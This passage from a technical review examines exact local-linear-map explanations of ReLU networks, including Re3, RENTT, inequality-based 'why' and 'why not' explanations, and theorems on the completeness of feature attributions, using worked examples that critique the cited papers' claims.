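Other networks divide their data among many more regions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026) present Re3, a method that computes the local linear map for each input and groups inputs by region. They trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers on five tabular datasets and counted the regions that contained training data.

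| Task | Hidden layers | Regions reached in training | Inputs in the largest region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boots or bags (Chu and colleagues) | 8, 2 | 3 | 99.9% |
| Coats or pullovers (Chu and colleagues) | 8, 2 | 18 | 98.4% |
| Iris species (Barua and colleagues) | 8 | 12 | 46.7% |
| Iris species (Barua and colleagues) | 16, 8, 4 | 35 | 26.7% |
| Diabetes, health survey (Barua and colleagues) | 8 | 14 | 66.6% |
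| Diabetes, health survey (Barua and colleagues) | 16, 8, 4 | 1,456 | 5.4% |
| Spam email (Barua and colleagues) | 8 | 195 | 11.0% |
| Spam email (Barua and colleagues) | 16, 8, 4 | 1,981 | 4.4% |

The last column counts regions for training inputs in Chu and colleagues and for test inputs in Barua and colleagues. In the deepest spam network, the test emails fell in 507 regions, 235 of which contained no training email, so a list of explanations compiled during training would have lacked those 235. With raw MNIST pixels as input, the images fell in between 9,921 and 9,996 regions, depending on the network, which is nearly one region per image. Each explanation is still exact, but it applies to hardly any real input other than the one it explains.

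Sudjianto and colleagues call regions that contain a single training example a critical issue for networks with more parameters than they need. Their toolkit, Aletheia, plots the weights of many local linear maps together and checks the size of each region. It can also merge neighbouring regions whose maps have similar weights, and absorb tiny regions into larger ones nearby. The simplified model is easier to read, but wherever a merged map replaces a region's own map, the explanation is exact only for the simplified model and approximate for the original network.

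### Scoring features by their contributions

Besides the weights, Re3 reports each feature's contribution, which is its weight multiplied by its value. In the two-input network of Gopinath and colleagues, class 1 leads by x₁ − x₂ = 3 at the input (1, −2), with x₁ contributing 1 and x₂ contributing 2. The contributions to a score plus the map's constant always equal the score exactly.

Barua and colleagues also calculate each feature's contribution to the probability of the predicted class and describe the result as exact. They multiply the score contributions by the slope of the softmax at the input. But the softmax is curved even where the network is linear, so this is exact only for vanishingly small changes. At (1, −2), the softmax converts the lead of 3 into a probability of 0.95, with a slope of about 0.045. The two contributions are about 0.05 and 0.09, or 0.14 together, but setting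 both inputs to zero lowers the probability by 0.45.

In tests, Re3 reproduced every prediction, as the theorem guarantees. Barua and colleagues also compared its ranking of features with those of LIME and SHAP, with the stated aim of matching established methods, not beating them. In the three-layer networks, the rankings agreed perfectly on the Iris flowers, where all three methods put petal width and petal length first. On spam, the rank correlation was 0.48 with LIME and 0.79 with SHAP. These correlations are hard to interpret, because agreement with an approximate method doesn't make exact weights any more exact, and disagreement may mean that the approximation is poor or that the two methods measure different things.

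The stability test repeated each method 50 times with different random seeds. Re3 gave identical rankings every time. On the spam data, the average correlation between runs was 0.094 for LIME's rankings and 0.508 for SHAP's. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a single run of LIME. However, Re3 is perfectly stable because it has no random step, and an explanation that gave every feature the same score would be just as stable.

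Re3 also offers "what-if" analysis, in which a user changes a feature and reads the new output from the map. This is exact as long as the input stays in its region. To estimate how far the input can move before leaving the region, Barua and colleagues divide each neuron's sum by the length of its weight vector and take the smallest result. For a neuron in the first layer, this is the distance from the input to the neuron's border. For a deeper neuron, the formula as written measures distance in the space of the previous layer's outputs. The input may reach the border with a smaller move, so the resulting "safe ranges" are not certified radii.

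Re3 also looks inside the network, by drawing diagrams in which the thickness of each connection shows its weight times the value passing through it. For one Iris flower in the two-layer network, neurons 2, 3 and 8 of the first layer fed neuron 1 of the second, which contributed most to the score for the species virginica. Barua and colleagues argue that these diagrams represent the network's real decision process because Re3's accuracy matches the network's. That inference depends on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that models with the same predictions use the same reasoning. Testing what an individual neuron does would require altering it and checking whether the output changes as the diagram suggests, because matching outputs can't show this.

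### Using the exact map to judge other methods

If the weights are exact, researchers can use them as a standard for other explanations. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* does this with RENTT, a method that converts a network into a decision tree with the same outputs. Each level of the tree corresponds to one hidden neuron. A node tests whether that neuron's sum, written in terms of the input, is positive, and each leaf stores a local linear map. In the two-input network, the first node tests x₁ − x₂ > 0 and the next x₁ + x₂ > 0. Where both hold, the third tests 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂ > 0. The input (1, 0) passes these three tests, fails the fourth, and reaches the leaf where class 1 leads by 0.6x₁ − 1.4x₂.

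A complete tree would double in size at every level, so RENTT builds only the branches that the available data use. Its running time grew roughly as the number of hidden neurons to the power 1.3 to 1.5, compared with a power of about 19 for an earlier algorithm. For eight small datasets and networks with hidden layers of eight and four neurons, the trees had 39 to 398 nodes. A network with layers of 64 and 32 neurons, which predicts forest types from 54 features, needed a tree of 7,638,684 nodes, although the network has only about 5,800 weights and biases. Extrapolating the trend to 10,000 hidden neurons gives a running time of 3 to 30 minutes, but a memory requirement of 31 to 630 gigabytes.

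The trees matched the networks' accuracy and error on every dataset. But if a new input has an activation pattern that did not occur in the data, the tree has no branch for it, and RENTT must get the missing weights from the original network. The equivalence therefore holds for the inputs used to build the tree, and extending it to all inputs requires a larger tree that keeps every reachable pattern.

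The RENTT paper describes the tree as sharing the network's inner logic. The tree keeps the order of the neurons and their on/off states, but it rewrites every check in terms of the original input, which hides how a later neuron combines the outputs of earlier ones. In the example, the check 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂ > 0 no longer shows that the neuron computes 0.5N₁₁ − 0.2N₁₂.

The most persuasive tests used networks that had learned known functions almost perfectly. For |x|, RENTT found a weight of −1 below zero and 1 above it. For 4x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, it found the expected weight of 4 for x₁. These tests show the map can recover what a network has learned, at least when the function is made of linear pieces.

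On the other datasets, the true feature importances are not independently known, so the paper used RENTT's own scores as the ground truth. LIME, SHAP and a related method called BreakDown differed from those scores by 153% to 549% of the typical score on regression tasks, and by 1,696% to 10,379% on classification tasks. The paper concludes that the established methods fail to capture true feature importance.

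Much of this gap may arise because RENTT measures a feature's contribution from zero, while SHAP and BreakDown measure departures from an average. Suppose a network computes 4x₁, and x₁ is 0.1 both on average and for the input being explained. RENTT gives a contribution of 0.4 and SHAP gives 0, and both are correct by their own definitions. For |x|, SHAP and BreakDown agreed with RENTT after an adjustment for this offset, but the main comparisons did not include that adjustment. In classification, RENTT also explains the score before the softmax. If the other methods explained probabilities, the difference in scale alone could produce enormous percentages.

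A further test applied the established methods to both the network and its equivalent tree. BreakDown's scores for the two differed by 226% on the Iris data. These methods use only a model's outputs, which are the same for both models, so the discrepancy must come from sampling or from how the experiment connected the models to the methods, not from the difference in internal structure.

On the small networks, RENTT computed local explanations 300 to 500 times faster than LIME and 1,800 to 7,500 times faster than SHAP.

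### From inequalities to "why" and "why not"

*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (by Woods, Ryan and Alexander) uses the region's inequalities as the explanation. It concerns control policies, networks that learn by trial and error which action an autonomous system should take. Earlier work on "why" questions often explained a simpler copy of the policy, which may act differently from the original. Woods and colleagues extract the conditions from the original network instead. To explain why an input gets its class, their algorithm goes through five steps:

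1. Run the network on the input and record the activation pattern.
2. Write down the inequalities that define the region, one for each hidden neuron.
3. For each rival class, add an inequality that requires the chosen class to have the higher score.
4. Remove redundant inequalities. For an inequality a · x ≤ c, use linear programming to find the largest value of a · x that the other inequalities allow. If it is no greater than c, the others already guarantee the inequality, so delete it.
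5. Return the inequalities that remain.

At (1, −2) in the two-input network, the first three steps give five inequalities: four for the hidden neurons and one for the class. Four of them reduce to x₁ − x₂ > 0, if we ignore whether zero counts as on or off, and the fifth is x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. The fourth step must delete duplicates one at a time. Each copy is redundant while another remains, so deleting them all at once would lose the condition. The answer to "why class 1?" is then x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.

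The algorithm solves about n linear programs for n neurons, and these can run in parallel. Woods and colleagues give the complexity as O(n), but this is the number of programs, not the running time, because each program gets larger as the network grows.

If no input in the region gets the rival class, a "why not" explanation requires searching other regions. The algorithm changes the state of one neuron in the pattern, writes the inequalities for the new region, adds those for the rival class, and uses linear programming to check whether any input satisfies them all. If changing one neuron never works, it tries every pair, then every set of three, and so on. When it finds a region where some input gets the rival class, it returns the inequalities that separate that region from the original.

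The search is quick if the rival class is one or two changes away. With 100 hidden neurons, there are 100 patterns one change away, 4,950 two changes away and 161,700 three changes away. In the worst case, the search must check all 2ⁿ patterns for n hidden neurons. Woods and colleagues expect it to stop early in practice, but this is a conjecture, because their paper is theoretical and includes no experiments or timings. Nobody has tested how often the explanations help anyone.

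The number of changes is also an imperfect measure of distance, because two regions can be neighbours in the input space but two or more steps apart in the search. In the two-input network, for example, the region of (1, −2) shares the border x₁ = x₂ with the region where all four neurons are off. Crossing into that region turns off both N₁₁ and N₂₁, because N₂₁ receives nothing once N₁₁ is off.

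The search is meant to avoid the heavy computation required by an earlier method, PICE, by Villani and colleagues (2024). According to *Causal Explanations*, PICE computes all of a network's regions, then produces exact counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to be different for the network to predict another class. Having all the regions makes it possible to prove that an explanation is minimally complete, but computing them is generally infeasible even for small networks. A faster version, PICE-Fast, is not exact but provides a lower bound on the probability that an explanation is accurate. Woods and colleagues keep exact inequalities but do not compute every region, so their search stops at the first suitable one it finds.

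### What "causal" means here

Woods and colleagues take the word "causal" from research on how people explain events. People ask what conditions led to an outcome and why an alternative did not occur, and the algorithms answer in terms of the input variables. Some claims about changing the input do follow from the geometry:

- If someone changes the input and every inequality in the "why" explanation still holds, the class stays the same. This is a guarantee for infinitely many inputs.
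- If no input in the region gets the rival class, reaching that class requires breaking at least one of the region's inequalities.
- If the search found nothing with fewer than d changes, any input that gets the rival class must change the states of at least d neurons.

A pattern can be sufficient for a class without being necessary, so the converse of the first claim does not follow. For example, the two-input network chooses class 1 exactly when x₁ > x₂ and 3x₁ > 7x₂. The sign of x₁ + x₂ is irrelevant to that rule, yet the explanation for (1, −2) includes a condition on it, and the explanation for (1, 0) includes the opposite condition. The paper calls its explanations minimally complete, but they are minimal only as descriptions of part of a region, not as descriptions of when the network makes the decision.

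"Why not" explanations have a similar gap. The algorithm stops when some input in the new region gets the rival class, but other inputs there may still get the original class. The inequalities it returns identify the neurons that must switch to enter that region, but omit the comparison of scores that decides the class inside it.

Claims about internal causes need different evidence. Woods and colleagues suggest that the inequalities show the decision-making of earlier layers better than a list of the region's corners does. But removing redundant inequalities makes them hard to read that way. At (1, −2), the remaining copy of x₁ − x₂ > 0 might come from N₁₁, N₂₁, N₂₂ or the comparison of classes, depending on the order in which the inequalities are tested for redundancy. All four choices describe the same set of inputs, so which copy remains is not evidence of which neuron mattered.

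The other condition, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, comes from N₁₂ being off. To test whether this neuron being off causes the decision, one could hold the input fixed and force N₁₂ to output 1. N₂₁ then falls from 1.5 to 1.3, N₂₂ stays at 0, and the decision is still class 1. This calculation uses the connections between the neurons, which the final list of inequalities does not contain.

The inequalities also do not describe causes in the world outside the network. For example, a vessel's speed and position affect each other over time, but an inequality may permit a combination of readings that the vessel could never produce. Changing a number in the input also differs from changing the vessel's course.

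### Reading hundreds of inequalities

Every inequality can involve every input feature, so explanations grow with both the number of neurons and the number of features. A network with 784 pixels and 300 hidden neurons gives 300 inequalities of 785 numbers each, or 235,500 in total, not counting the class comparisons. Removing redundant inequalities can shorten an explanation a great deal. For Chu and colleagues' constrained networks, two inequalities were enough to bound the largest region in the boots-and-bags task, and four were enough in the coats-and-pullovers task. But those networks had only ten hidden neurons, and Woods and colleagues expect redundancy mainly when there are few input features.

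They propose listing the region's corners as an alternative, which gives the lowest and highest value of each feature. These ranges are much easier to read, but they lose information. For example, a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) has a range of 0 to 1 for each feature, yet the point (1, 1) lies outside it. An exact description requires the corners themselves, and even a simple box with 16 features has 65,536 of them, which limits the approach to policies with very few inputs.

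A better option is to simplify the network before explaining it. Chu and colleagues' constraints turned cluttered weights into recognisable parts of clothes, such as a coat collar, while test accuracy on coats and pullovers fell only from 86.8% to 86.7%. Woods and colleagues similarly suggest training or pruning networks so that most weights are zero. The explanation remains exact because it describes the simpler network that people will use.

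Barua and colleagues reduced the number of inputs instead. They used convolutional layers to turn each image into 128 features and applied Re3 only to the layers after that. On MNIST this cut the number of regions by 50% to 67%. The map is exact in terms of the 128 features, but the weights don't show which parts of the image mattered unless those features are also explained.

Summarising an explanation afterwards is easier, but loses some exactness. A list of the ten largest weights out of 784 no longer reproduces the output. Averaging over regions can be even less faithful. RENTT's global feature effect averages the weights of all the regions that the data reach. For a network that computes |x| with two regions, it averages −1 and 1 to get 0, although x alone determines the output. RENTT also reports average contributions without their signs, which avoids the cancellation but hides the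 change of direction.

Nobody has yet measured how well people understand any of these forms. Both *Causal Explanations* and *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* call for studies with users, and Woods and colleagues also want feedback from regulators in fields such as shipping.

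## Why a constant attribution cannot account for the whole output

OpenBox and Re3 return the constant of the local linear map along with its weights. A heatmap of the weights leaves the constant out, because it doesn't belong to any pixel, so the heatmap generally doesn't account for the whole output. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that, in general, no attribution for piecewise linear functions can both stay constant on each linear piece and account for the whole output. The result covers every method that gives one score per feature, however it computes the scores.

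### One number too few

An attribution has what Srinivas and Fleuret call weak dependence if it gives the same scores to every input on a linear piece, and those scores depend only on the piece's weights w and constant b. The weights themselves have this property. An attribution S is complete if some function φ recovers the output from the scores and the input, so that

φ(S(x), x) = f(x)

for every function f and every input x. Many papers use "complete" more narrowly, to mean that the scores add up to the output. Under that definition the conflict would be obvious, since constant scores have a constant sum while the output varies across the piece. The broader definition lets φ multiply each weight by its input first, so the theorem rules out more.

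The proof compares the number of parameters with the number of scores. With D input features, an affine function w · x + b has D + 1 parameters (D weights and a constant), but an attribution has only D scores. Under weak dependence, two different affine functions must therefore have the same scores. Completeness requires φ to return each function's output from its scores and the input, so these two functions must have the same output throughout the piece. But affine functions that agree throughout an open set have identical weights and constants, which contradicts the two functions being different.

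For example, the one-neuron networks ReLU(x) − 1 and ReLU(x) + 4 both have weight 1 for every x above zero, but at x = 0.5 they output −0.5 and 4.5 and so make opposite decisions.

Counting parameters isn't strictly enough, because one real number can encode two others, for example by interleaving their decimal digits. An attribution could therefore encode the constant in one of its scores and satisfy both definitions. That score would be useless as a measure of importance and would jump erratically as the network's weights changed. Requiring the scores to vary continuously with w and b rules this out, because a continuous map from D + 1 dimensions to D always sends some distinct points to the same point.

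Using a baseline, a reference input x₀ such as an all-black image, doesn't generally solve the problem either. An attribution is complete with a baseline if some function recovers f(x) − f(x₀) from the two inputs and their scores. If x and x₀ lie on pieces with constants b and b₀, then f(x) − f(x₀) includes b − b₀, which the weights of the two pieces don't contain.

The theorem has exceptions. The constants cancel if x and x₀ lie on the same piece or if the function is linear everywhere, and they are all zero in a network without biases.

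### Networks without biases

The two-input network of Gopinath and colleagues has no biases, so the contributions of 1 and 2 at (1, −2) add up to all of class 1's lead. Its weights are constant on each region and account for the whole output.

Larger networks can also work without biases. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) trained three image classifiers with and without biases on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and measured how often the correct category was among the network's top five predictions.

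| Network | With biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% |

Removing the biases from a trained network is riskier. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, set the biases to zero in more than 20 ImageNet classifiers and destroyed the performance of most modern ones. All the sensitive networks used batch normalisation, a rescaling step with its own biases. Further training restored more than 99% of the performance of one, a ResNet-50. The resulting explanation describes the retrained network, so it is useful only if people use that network.

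Some rules also need a bias. Without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number k multiplies every neuron's sum by k, so no neuron switches on or off and f(kx) = k f(x). The predicted class therefore doesn't depend on an image's contrast, and Hesse and colleagues confirmed that lowering the contrast did not reduce the accuracy of their bias-free AlexNet. But a network with a single input and no biases must also give every positive x the same class, so it cannot learn the rule "positive above 1", which ReLU(x) − 1 expresses with one bias. Hesse and colleagues recommend checking whether a network can do without its biases before removing them.

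### Integrated gradients inside one region

The best-known way to keep completeness is to give up weak dependence. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, do this with a method called integrated gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as still the most widely used of the methods that average gradients along a path. For a baseline x′, the score of feature i is

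IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

A feature's score is its average gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, multiplied by how far the feature moved. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′). Computing them usually means approximating them with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

Srinivas and Fleuret show how the scores behave with a function of two inputs. It equals x₁ + 3x₂ where both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ where both are above 1. They set it to zero everywhere else, which makes it jump, so no ReLU network computes it exactly. However, the continuous function

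x₁ + 3x₂ + 2ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 2ReLU(x₂ − 1)

agrees with it on both pieces, and a ReLU network can compute that.

For the baseline (0, 0) and an input (t, t) with t above 1, the path crosses from one piece to the other at (1, 1). By that point, x₁ has added 1 to the output and x₂ has added 3. From there to (t, t), x₁ adds 3(t − 1) and x₂ adds t − 1. The scores are therefore 3t − 2 for x₁ and t + 2 for x₂.

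| Input | Output | Integrated gradients | Weights times inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 2.5 and 3.5 | 4.5 and 1.5 |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 4 and 4 | 6 and 2 |
| (4, 4) | 16 | 10 and 6 | 12 and 4 |

All three inputs lie on the piece 3x₁ + x₂, where a small change to x₁ has three times the effect of the same change to x₂. Yet integrated gradients give x₂ the larger attribution at (1.5, 1.5), give both the same attribution at (2, 2), and give x₁ the larger one at (4, 4). Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive.

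Integrated gradients measure how the output builds up along the path from the baseline, so the result is counter-intuitive only if one reads the scores as sensitivities. At (1.5, 1.5), four of the six units of output came from the part of the path where x₂ had the larger weight. The example also exaggerates the dilemma. The constant happens to be zero on both pieces, so the weights alone recover the output, as the last column shows. Integrated gradients vary within the region here because of how the method works, not because the theorem requires it.

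The scores also depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (1.2, 1.2), which lies on the same piece as all three inputs, the scores at (1.5, 1.5) would be 0.9 and 0.3, in the same ratio as the weights. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews several alternatives to a fixed baseline. One averages over many baselines. Another uses the nearest input that gets a different class, because the weights of a region far from any decision boundary may do little to explain why the network chose one class over another.

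### A zero weight on the feature that mattered

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate their objection to plain gradients with the network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the neuron's sum is 1 − 2 = −1, so the neuron is off. The local linear map is 0 · x + 1 there and on the rest of the region x ≥ 1. In this situation, which researchers call saturation, the weight of zero suggests that x played no part, although the output would have been 0 if x had been 0.

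A verifier could correctly prove that the weight stays at zero for every input within a distance of 1 from x = 2, and the explanation would still omit the only feature the network has.

Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 do better. The gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which equals the whole change in output. But the score does not show that there is a threshold at 1.

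A full region explanation consists of the weight 0, the constant 1 and the inequality x ≥ 1. The constant accounts for the output that the weight does not explain, and the inequality shows the role of x, since the output stays at 1 as long as x is at least 1. A heatmap leaves out the constant and the inequality, and therefore much of the reason for the output.

Even these parts don't show whether the output is 1 because x ≥ 1. At x = 2, the network 1 − 0 · ReLU(1 − x) has the same pattern, weight, constant and inequality as the original, but it outputs 1 for every x. Telling the two networks apart requires checking inputs where x < 1, for which the original outputs x and the other still outputs 1.

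### Splitting the constant into bias gradients

Srinivas and Fleuret solve this by scoring neurons as well as input features. Their derivation starts from a network without biases. For a small positive ε, f((1 + ε)x) = (1 + ε)f(x), so the output grows by εf(x). The gradient gives this growth as ε∇f(x) · x. The two are equal, so f(x) = ∇f(x) · x.

Now take a network with biases, and treat each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The enlarged network has no biases, so the same equation applies to it:

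f(x) = ∇ₓf(x) · x + ∇_b f(x) · b.

Here ∇ₓf is the input gradient, which is the weights of the local linear map. Multiplying each bias by the gradient of the output with respect to that bias gives the bias gradients. The input gradient and the bias gradients together form the full gradient, which has D + F numbers for a network with D inputs and F biases.

The bias gradients split the constant of the local linear map into one share per bias. For a network with two hidden layers, that constant is W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃. The bias of any neuron that is off gets a share of zero. The shares stay constant within a region because the matrices D₁ and D₂ do. Adding the shares to the weighted inputs gives the exact output, so the full gradient has both weak dependence and completeness. This doesn't contradict the theorem because the full gradient contains more than D numbers.

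An attribution that includes the biases can sum to the output without showing a reader how the input affected it. In the saturated network a − ReLU(b − x), with a = b = 1, the contributions at x = 2 are 0 from x, 1 from a and 0 from b. The sum is right, but all the credit goes to a, which is the same for every input. The neuron that x switched off gets none, although switching it off raised the output to 1. At x = 0.5, where the neuron is on, the contributions are 0.5 from x, 1 from a and −1 from b. A reader would have to compare the two lists to discover that a large x removes the −1.

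The length of the full gradient is another obstacle. For one score of a network with 784 input pixels and 300 hidden neurons, it has 784 weights and 301 bias shares, and most of those shares belong to neurons with no obvious meaning.

In convolutional networks, neurons have positions in the image, so Srinivas and Fleuret turn the bias gradients into pictures. They take absolute values, rescale each picture to between 0 and 1, enlarge it to the size of the image and add the pictures together. The resulting heatmap, called FullGrad, again has one score per pixel, so the theorem applies to it. They acknowledge that FullGrad is only approximate. Wang and colleagues add that in practice it drops the bias gradients of fully connected layers, and that nobody knows how to adapt it to tables or text.

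FullGrad still did well in tests. When Srinivas and Fleuret blacked out the lowest-scoring pixels in ImageNet photographs, the output of a VGG-16 network changed less with FullGrad than with the other methods they tried. They also removed the highest-scoring pixels from CIFAR-100 images and retrained a classifier on what was left. Its accuracy fell most when FullGrad had chosen the pixels. But the exact decomposition doesn't determine which heatmap to draw, and the best way of processing the heatmaps depended on the test. Keeping the signs worked much better than taking absolute values for turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, but it made the results worse on the two main tests.

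### Does the constant matter in practice?

The constant can carry a lot of information. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network used only the bias term of its local linear map and still classified more than 30% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly, compared with 1% for random guessing. The constant depends on the input only through the activation pattern, so in that network the pattern alone gives considerable information about the class. In the boots-and-bags network of Chu and colleagues, by contrast, one pattern covered almost all the images of both boots and bags.

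Grabska-Barwińska doubts that heatmaps need to account for the whole output. She compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a version retrained without biases, in which the pixels' contributions add up to the whole score. For a photograph of a gazelle, the ordinary network gave a score of 18.3, but the contributions at many of its layers had a negative sum, and the biases made up the difference. In the bias-free network, the contributions at every layer added up to the score of 20.2.

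To judge the heatmaps, Grabska-Barwińska changed pixels in the order a heatmap suggested until the network's decision flipped, then compared the result with the result from a heatmap made for a different image. Maps that showed the sign of each contribution were more accurate for the bias-free network, but those that showed only importance hardly improved, and the best maps did not improve at all. She concludes that completeness is not essential for interpretability. She also got better heatmaps by replacing FullGrad's bias gradients with the contributions of hidden neurons' outputs.

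These results are good evidence that a picture can show the important parts of an image without accounting for the whole score. They don't show that the constant is unnecessary for calculating an output or finding where a decision changes.

### What complete attributions leave out

If weights alone omit part of the output, using a complete attribution instead also has a serious drawback. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for moderately rich classes of models, which easily include neural networks, an attribution method that is both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at showing how the model behaves near the input. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and linear if its scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of its scores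 for each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

A single input feature is enough to see why. With the baseline 0, completeness fixes the score at x = 2 as f(2) − f(0), whatever the method. Consider three networks:

- 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is flat at x = 2;
- ReLU(x − 1), which is rising there;
- 2ReLU(x) − 3ReLU(x − 1), which is falling there.

Each network outputs 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, so each gives x a score of 1. Someone who sees only that score can only guess whether a slightly larger x would raise the output. A rule that answers "yes" with probability p is right with probability p for the rising network and 1 − p for the falling one. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for someone who had not seen the score.

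The example depends on two conditions. The possible models must be able to change slope between the baseline and the input. If the network were known to be affine, a score of 1 would determine the slope. The baseline must also lie outside the neighbourhood, because otherwise the score would measure a change within it.

This result does not apply to gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient is enough to answer the question in a small enough neighbourhood, while complete and linear methods can fail however small the neighbourhood is. In the three networks, the gradients at x = 2 are 0, 1 and −1, which are correct. The theorem doesn't specify how small the neighbourhood must be for a given network, but for a ReLU network any ball within a certified radius is small enough. This is an argument for region explanations over integrated gradients and SHAP when the question concerns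 small changes.

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs. This simple approach can outperform complicated attribution methods. It gives no guarantee about untested inputs, but a verifier could add one.

### Other limits on one score per feature

Completeness doesn't determine the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with the baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients give the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values, the rule behind SHAP, give each input ½. Both methods are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

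Interactions between features cause a further problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that predict by adding up one contribution per feature. It compares the summed contributions of every subset of features with the effect of inserting that subset into an empty input. Suppose the output should be 1 if two features are both present and 0 otherwise. Each feature alone should then contribute 0, but the pair should contribute 1. For contributions a₁ and a₂, the total error is |a₁| + |a₂| + |1 − a₁ − a₂|, which can't fall below 1. In the cases calculated there, the smallest possible error grew exponentially with the number of features. Scoring suitable groups of features instead can reduce it to zero.

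For features that are either 0 or 1, the network ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 only when both features are 1. At (1, 1), its local linear map is x₁ + x₂ − 1. The weights correctly predict that deleting either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, but they add up to 2, not 1, because the constant −1 belongs to neither feature by itself. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) split this constant equally between the features, giving each a score of ½. Those scores add up to 1, but they wrongly suggest that deleting one feature would leave an output of ½.

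Later impossibility results concern different requirements. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP is not informative about decision trees in general, but is informative if the tree is known to be shallow. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns rankings of strongly correlated features and defines stability across different trained models, so it doesn't limit what one can prove about a single region of one network.

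### Which region explanations the theorem affects

Srinivas and Fleuret's theorem applies to region explanations that consist of the weights alone. Multiplying the weights by the input values, as Re3 does, makes the scores vary within the region but still leaves out the constant term. Adding the constant as a separate number restores completeness. The explanation then has one number for each of the D + 1 parameters, so the constant doesn't need to be split into bias gradients.

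Readers who know the input, the weights and the network's score can calculate the constant as b = f(x) − w · x. For ReLU(x) − 1 at x = 0.5, the score is −0.5 and the weight is 1, so b = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. The definition of completeness doesn't allow φ to use the score, which is reasonable when the aim is to explain the score. In practice, leaving out the constant does most harm when people see a heatmap and a class label but no scores.

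The inequalities mark where the weights and constant apply. A certified radius can replace them for a smaller set of inputs. An explanation that includes the weights, constant and inequalities is therefore the same for every input in the region and complete there, and the theorem does not apply to it.

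## Whether the linear map shows the network's actual computation

To be faithful, a region explanation must reflect how the network decides, as well as reproducing its outputs. Whether it does depends on what we mean by the network's computation, which could be any of these:

- The regional function is the rule that pairs each input in the region with an output. The local linear map determines it completely.
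- The hidden values are the numbers that the neurons produce, layer by layer, on the way to the output. The map doesn't determine them, because multiplying the weight matrices together erases the intermediate steps.
- The switching is the process by which an input turns each neuron on or off. The map takes the on/off states as given. The region's inequalities describe when those states hold, but not what happens once one of them changes.

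Jacovi and Goldberg's model assumption is that models with the same predictions share the same reasoning. This would not establish that the linear map shows the network's actual computation, because the assumption applies to networks that agree on all inputs, and a region explanation covers only some inputs.

### Different networks with the same map

Take two networks with inputs x₁ and x₂:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) and g(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

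The network f passes each input through its own hidden neuron and adds the results, while g adds the inputs first and passes the sum through a single neuron. Wherever both inputs are positive, every neuron is on and both networks equal x₁ + x₂, with weights (1, 1) and no constant. A verifier could prove for both networks that every input closer than 1 to (2, 1) has the same activation pattern as (2, 1). The weights and certificates would then be identical, even though at (2, 1) f computes 2 and 1 in separate neurons before adding them, and g computes only their sum, 3.

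The networks f and g give the same output for every input with two positive coordinates, but they can differ elsewhere. At (2, −1), the second neuron of f is off and f outputs 2, while the neuron of g is still on and g outputs 1.

The inequalities help in this case. The region of f is x₁ > 0 and x₂ > 0, whereas that of g is x₁ + x₂ > 0, which already includes (2, −1). But we can't rely on the inequalities to reveal such differences. Consider a third network:

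h(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(−x₂).

When both inputs are positive, only h's first neuron is on, so h also equals x₁ + x₂. Its other two neurons are off, which gives the inequalities x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0. h therefore has the same full region explanation as f, apart from the borders, even though h adds the inputs before applying a ReLU and f adds them afterwards.

| | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|
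| Hidden neurons' outputs at (2, 1) | 2, 1 | 3 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Network's output at (2, 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Network's output at (2, −1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Outputs from many regions can reveal much more about the inside of a network. Rolnick and Körding wrote an algorithm that locates the borders between regions using only queries to the network, then works out the neurons' weights from the borders' angles and the places where they bend. In tests, it reconstructed the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. It would find borders along x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 for f, and the single border x₁ + x₂ = 0 for g. A certified ball contains no borders, so it provides none of the evidence this method uses.

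### Does a regional explanation owe anything more?

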